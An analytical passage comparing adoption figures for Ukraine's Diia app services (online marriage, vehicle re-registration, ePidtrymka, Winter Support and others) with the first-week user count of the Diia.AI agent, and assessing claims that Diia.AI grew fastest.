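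Even fewer people have used Diia to re-register vehicles. The seller starts the process in the app, the buyer confirms it with a QR code or a link, and the registration document arrives by post. Ukrainians completed more than 76,000 such sales in part of 2026. Since each sale has a buyer and a seller, up to about 152,000 people took part.

Razomua.media calls vehicle re-registration the most popular "transactional" service of the year, though the category must be narrow, because it clearly leaves out Winter Support. If only 8% of Diia.AI's first million users had received an extract or paid a fine, the agent would have completed more transactions in a week than vehicle re-registration had in months.

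### Online marriage: 1.3 million proposals, 600 weddings

Far more people have tried Diia's online marriage service than have completed it. By late 2024, users had made more than 1.3 million marriage proposals through Diia, according to UNN's *Second after Google*. Some 6,700 couples had gone on to apply for marriage, and a little over 600 had married.

The 1.3 million marriage proposals made through Diia were equal to about 6% of its 21 million users at the time, a larger share than Diia.AI reached in its first week. But only about one proposal in 190 had led to an application, and about one in 2,200 to a marriage, so the number of proposals does not measure how many people used Diia to get married.

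The two drops probably have different causes. A proposal in an app is free and has no legal effect, so people could send one as a joke, to see how it looked, or to someone they had already agreed to marry at a registry office. Most of them never meant to order the service. The couples who applied did mean to, but many were probably still waiting for a date or for the state to handle more ceremonies.

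At the end of 2025 Diia was registering 270 online marriages a day, according to dev.ua, so it needed little more than two days to match the earlier total of 600. The service turned out to be useful, but nobody could have known that in 2024 from the number of proposals.

It is not clear how long the first million proposals took, partly because sources disagree about when the service began. Dev.ua says it launched in 2025, and razomua.media says it opened in February, apparently in 2026. Neither date fits UNN's report of 600 marriages. These later dates may refer to wider releases after a test.

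The drop is much smaller for services that pay money. According to PrivatBank (2021), its customers had more than 4 million ePidtrymka cards on 31 December 2021, and 3.4 million of them had received the payment. That is about 85%, and the bank was still making payments. On the portal, Diia.AI issued about three income certificates for every 100 users, a rate much closer to that of online marriage than to that of ePidtrymka.

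### The cases side by side

| Service | Launch | Unit counted | Time to one million | Diia app users then | Main reason to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diia app | 6 February 2020 | People who "used" it, possibly downloads | 3 days | None | Convenience and novelty |
| COVID certificates | EU recognition from 20 August 2021 | International certificates | About 5 weeks | Over 6 million | Need: travel |
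| ePidtrymka cards at PrivatBank | 15 December 2021 | Bank cards opened | 1 day | About 12 million | Money |
| ePidtrymka in Diia | 19 December 2021 | Applicants | Unknown, probably 1–2 days | About 12 million | Money |
| Online marriage | By late 2024 | Proposals | Unknown | 21 million | Free to try |
| Winter eSupport | 1 December 2024 | Applications | Half a day | About 21 million | Money |
| Winter Support | 15 November 2025 | Applications | Between 2 hours and a day | About 23 million | Money |
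| Diia.AI in the app | 14 May 2026 | People who "used" it | About a week | 24 million | Free to try |
| eMaliatko | – | Families | Not reached: over 600,000 | 24 million in 2026 | Need and money |
| Vehicle re-registration | After late 2023 | Sales | Not reached: over 76,000 in part of 2026 | 24 million | Need |

The date for vehicle re-registration comes from the news site Babel, which listed it among the services still in development in late 2023.

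### Which comparisons are fair

Winter Support's uptake was faster than Diia.AI's, so the claim that Diia.AI was faster than *any* earlier service is false. The comparison is a poor measure of whether people like the agent, because nearly everyone can use 1,000 hryvnias, whereas an extract is useful only to someone who happens to need one that week. Diia.AI could not reasonably have been expected to match Winter Support's first day.

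Uptake of ePidtrymka, and to a lesser extent of COVID certificates, is evidence of demand for money and travel as much as for Diia. People went to a good deal of trouble, such as opening a new bank card or obtaining an electronic signature, because they wanted the money or the ability to travel.

Online marriage proposals are the closest comparison for Diia.AI's user count. Both were free new features in an app that more than 20 million people already had, and people could try either without qualifying for or committing to anything. For each, the ministry announced a large number that combined people who wanted the service with people who were curious about it. The main difference is that some Diia.AI users got useful advice without ordering a document, while a proposal on its own is not much use as a public service.

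The app's launch in 2020 is the next best match, because the app was also new and officials also measured its uptake by how many people "used" it. The app attracted more interest, since its first million users were people who had never heard of Diia. Diia.AI's later growth was faster, but mostly because it was offered in the app.

Comparing Diia.AI's one million users with eMaliatko's 600,000 families or the 76,000 vehicle sales would be misleading, because the earlier figures count completed services. The comparable figure for Diia.AI is the number of services it has completed, adjusted for how many people needed an extract or had a fine to pay.

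Diia.AI may still be the fastest feature inside the app to reach a million users without offering money, which is a narrower claim than razomua.media's. It was much faster than COVID certificates, which people had a practical reason to want. Online marriage is the obvious possible exception. If its first million proposals took less than a week, the narrower claim is false too.
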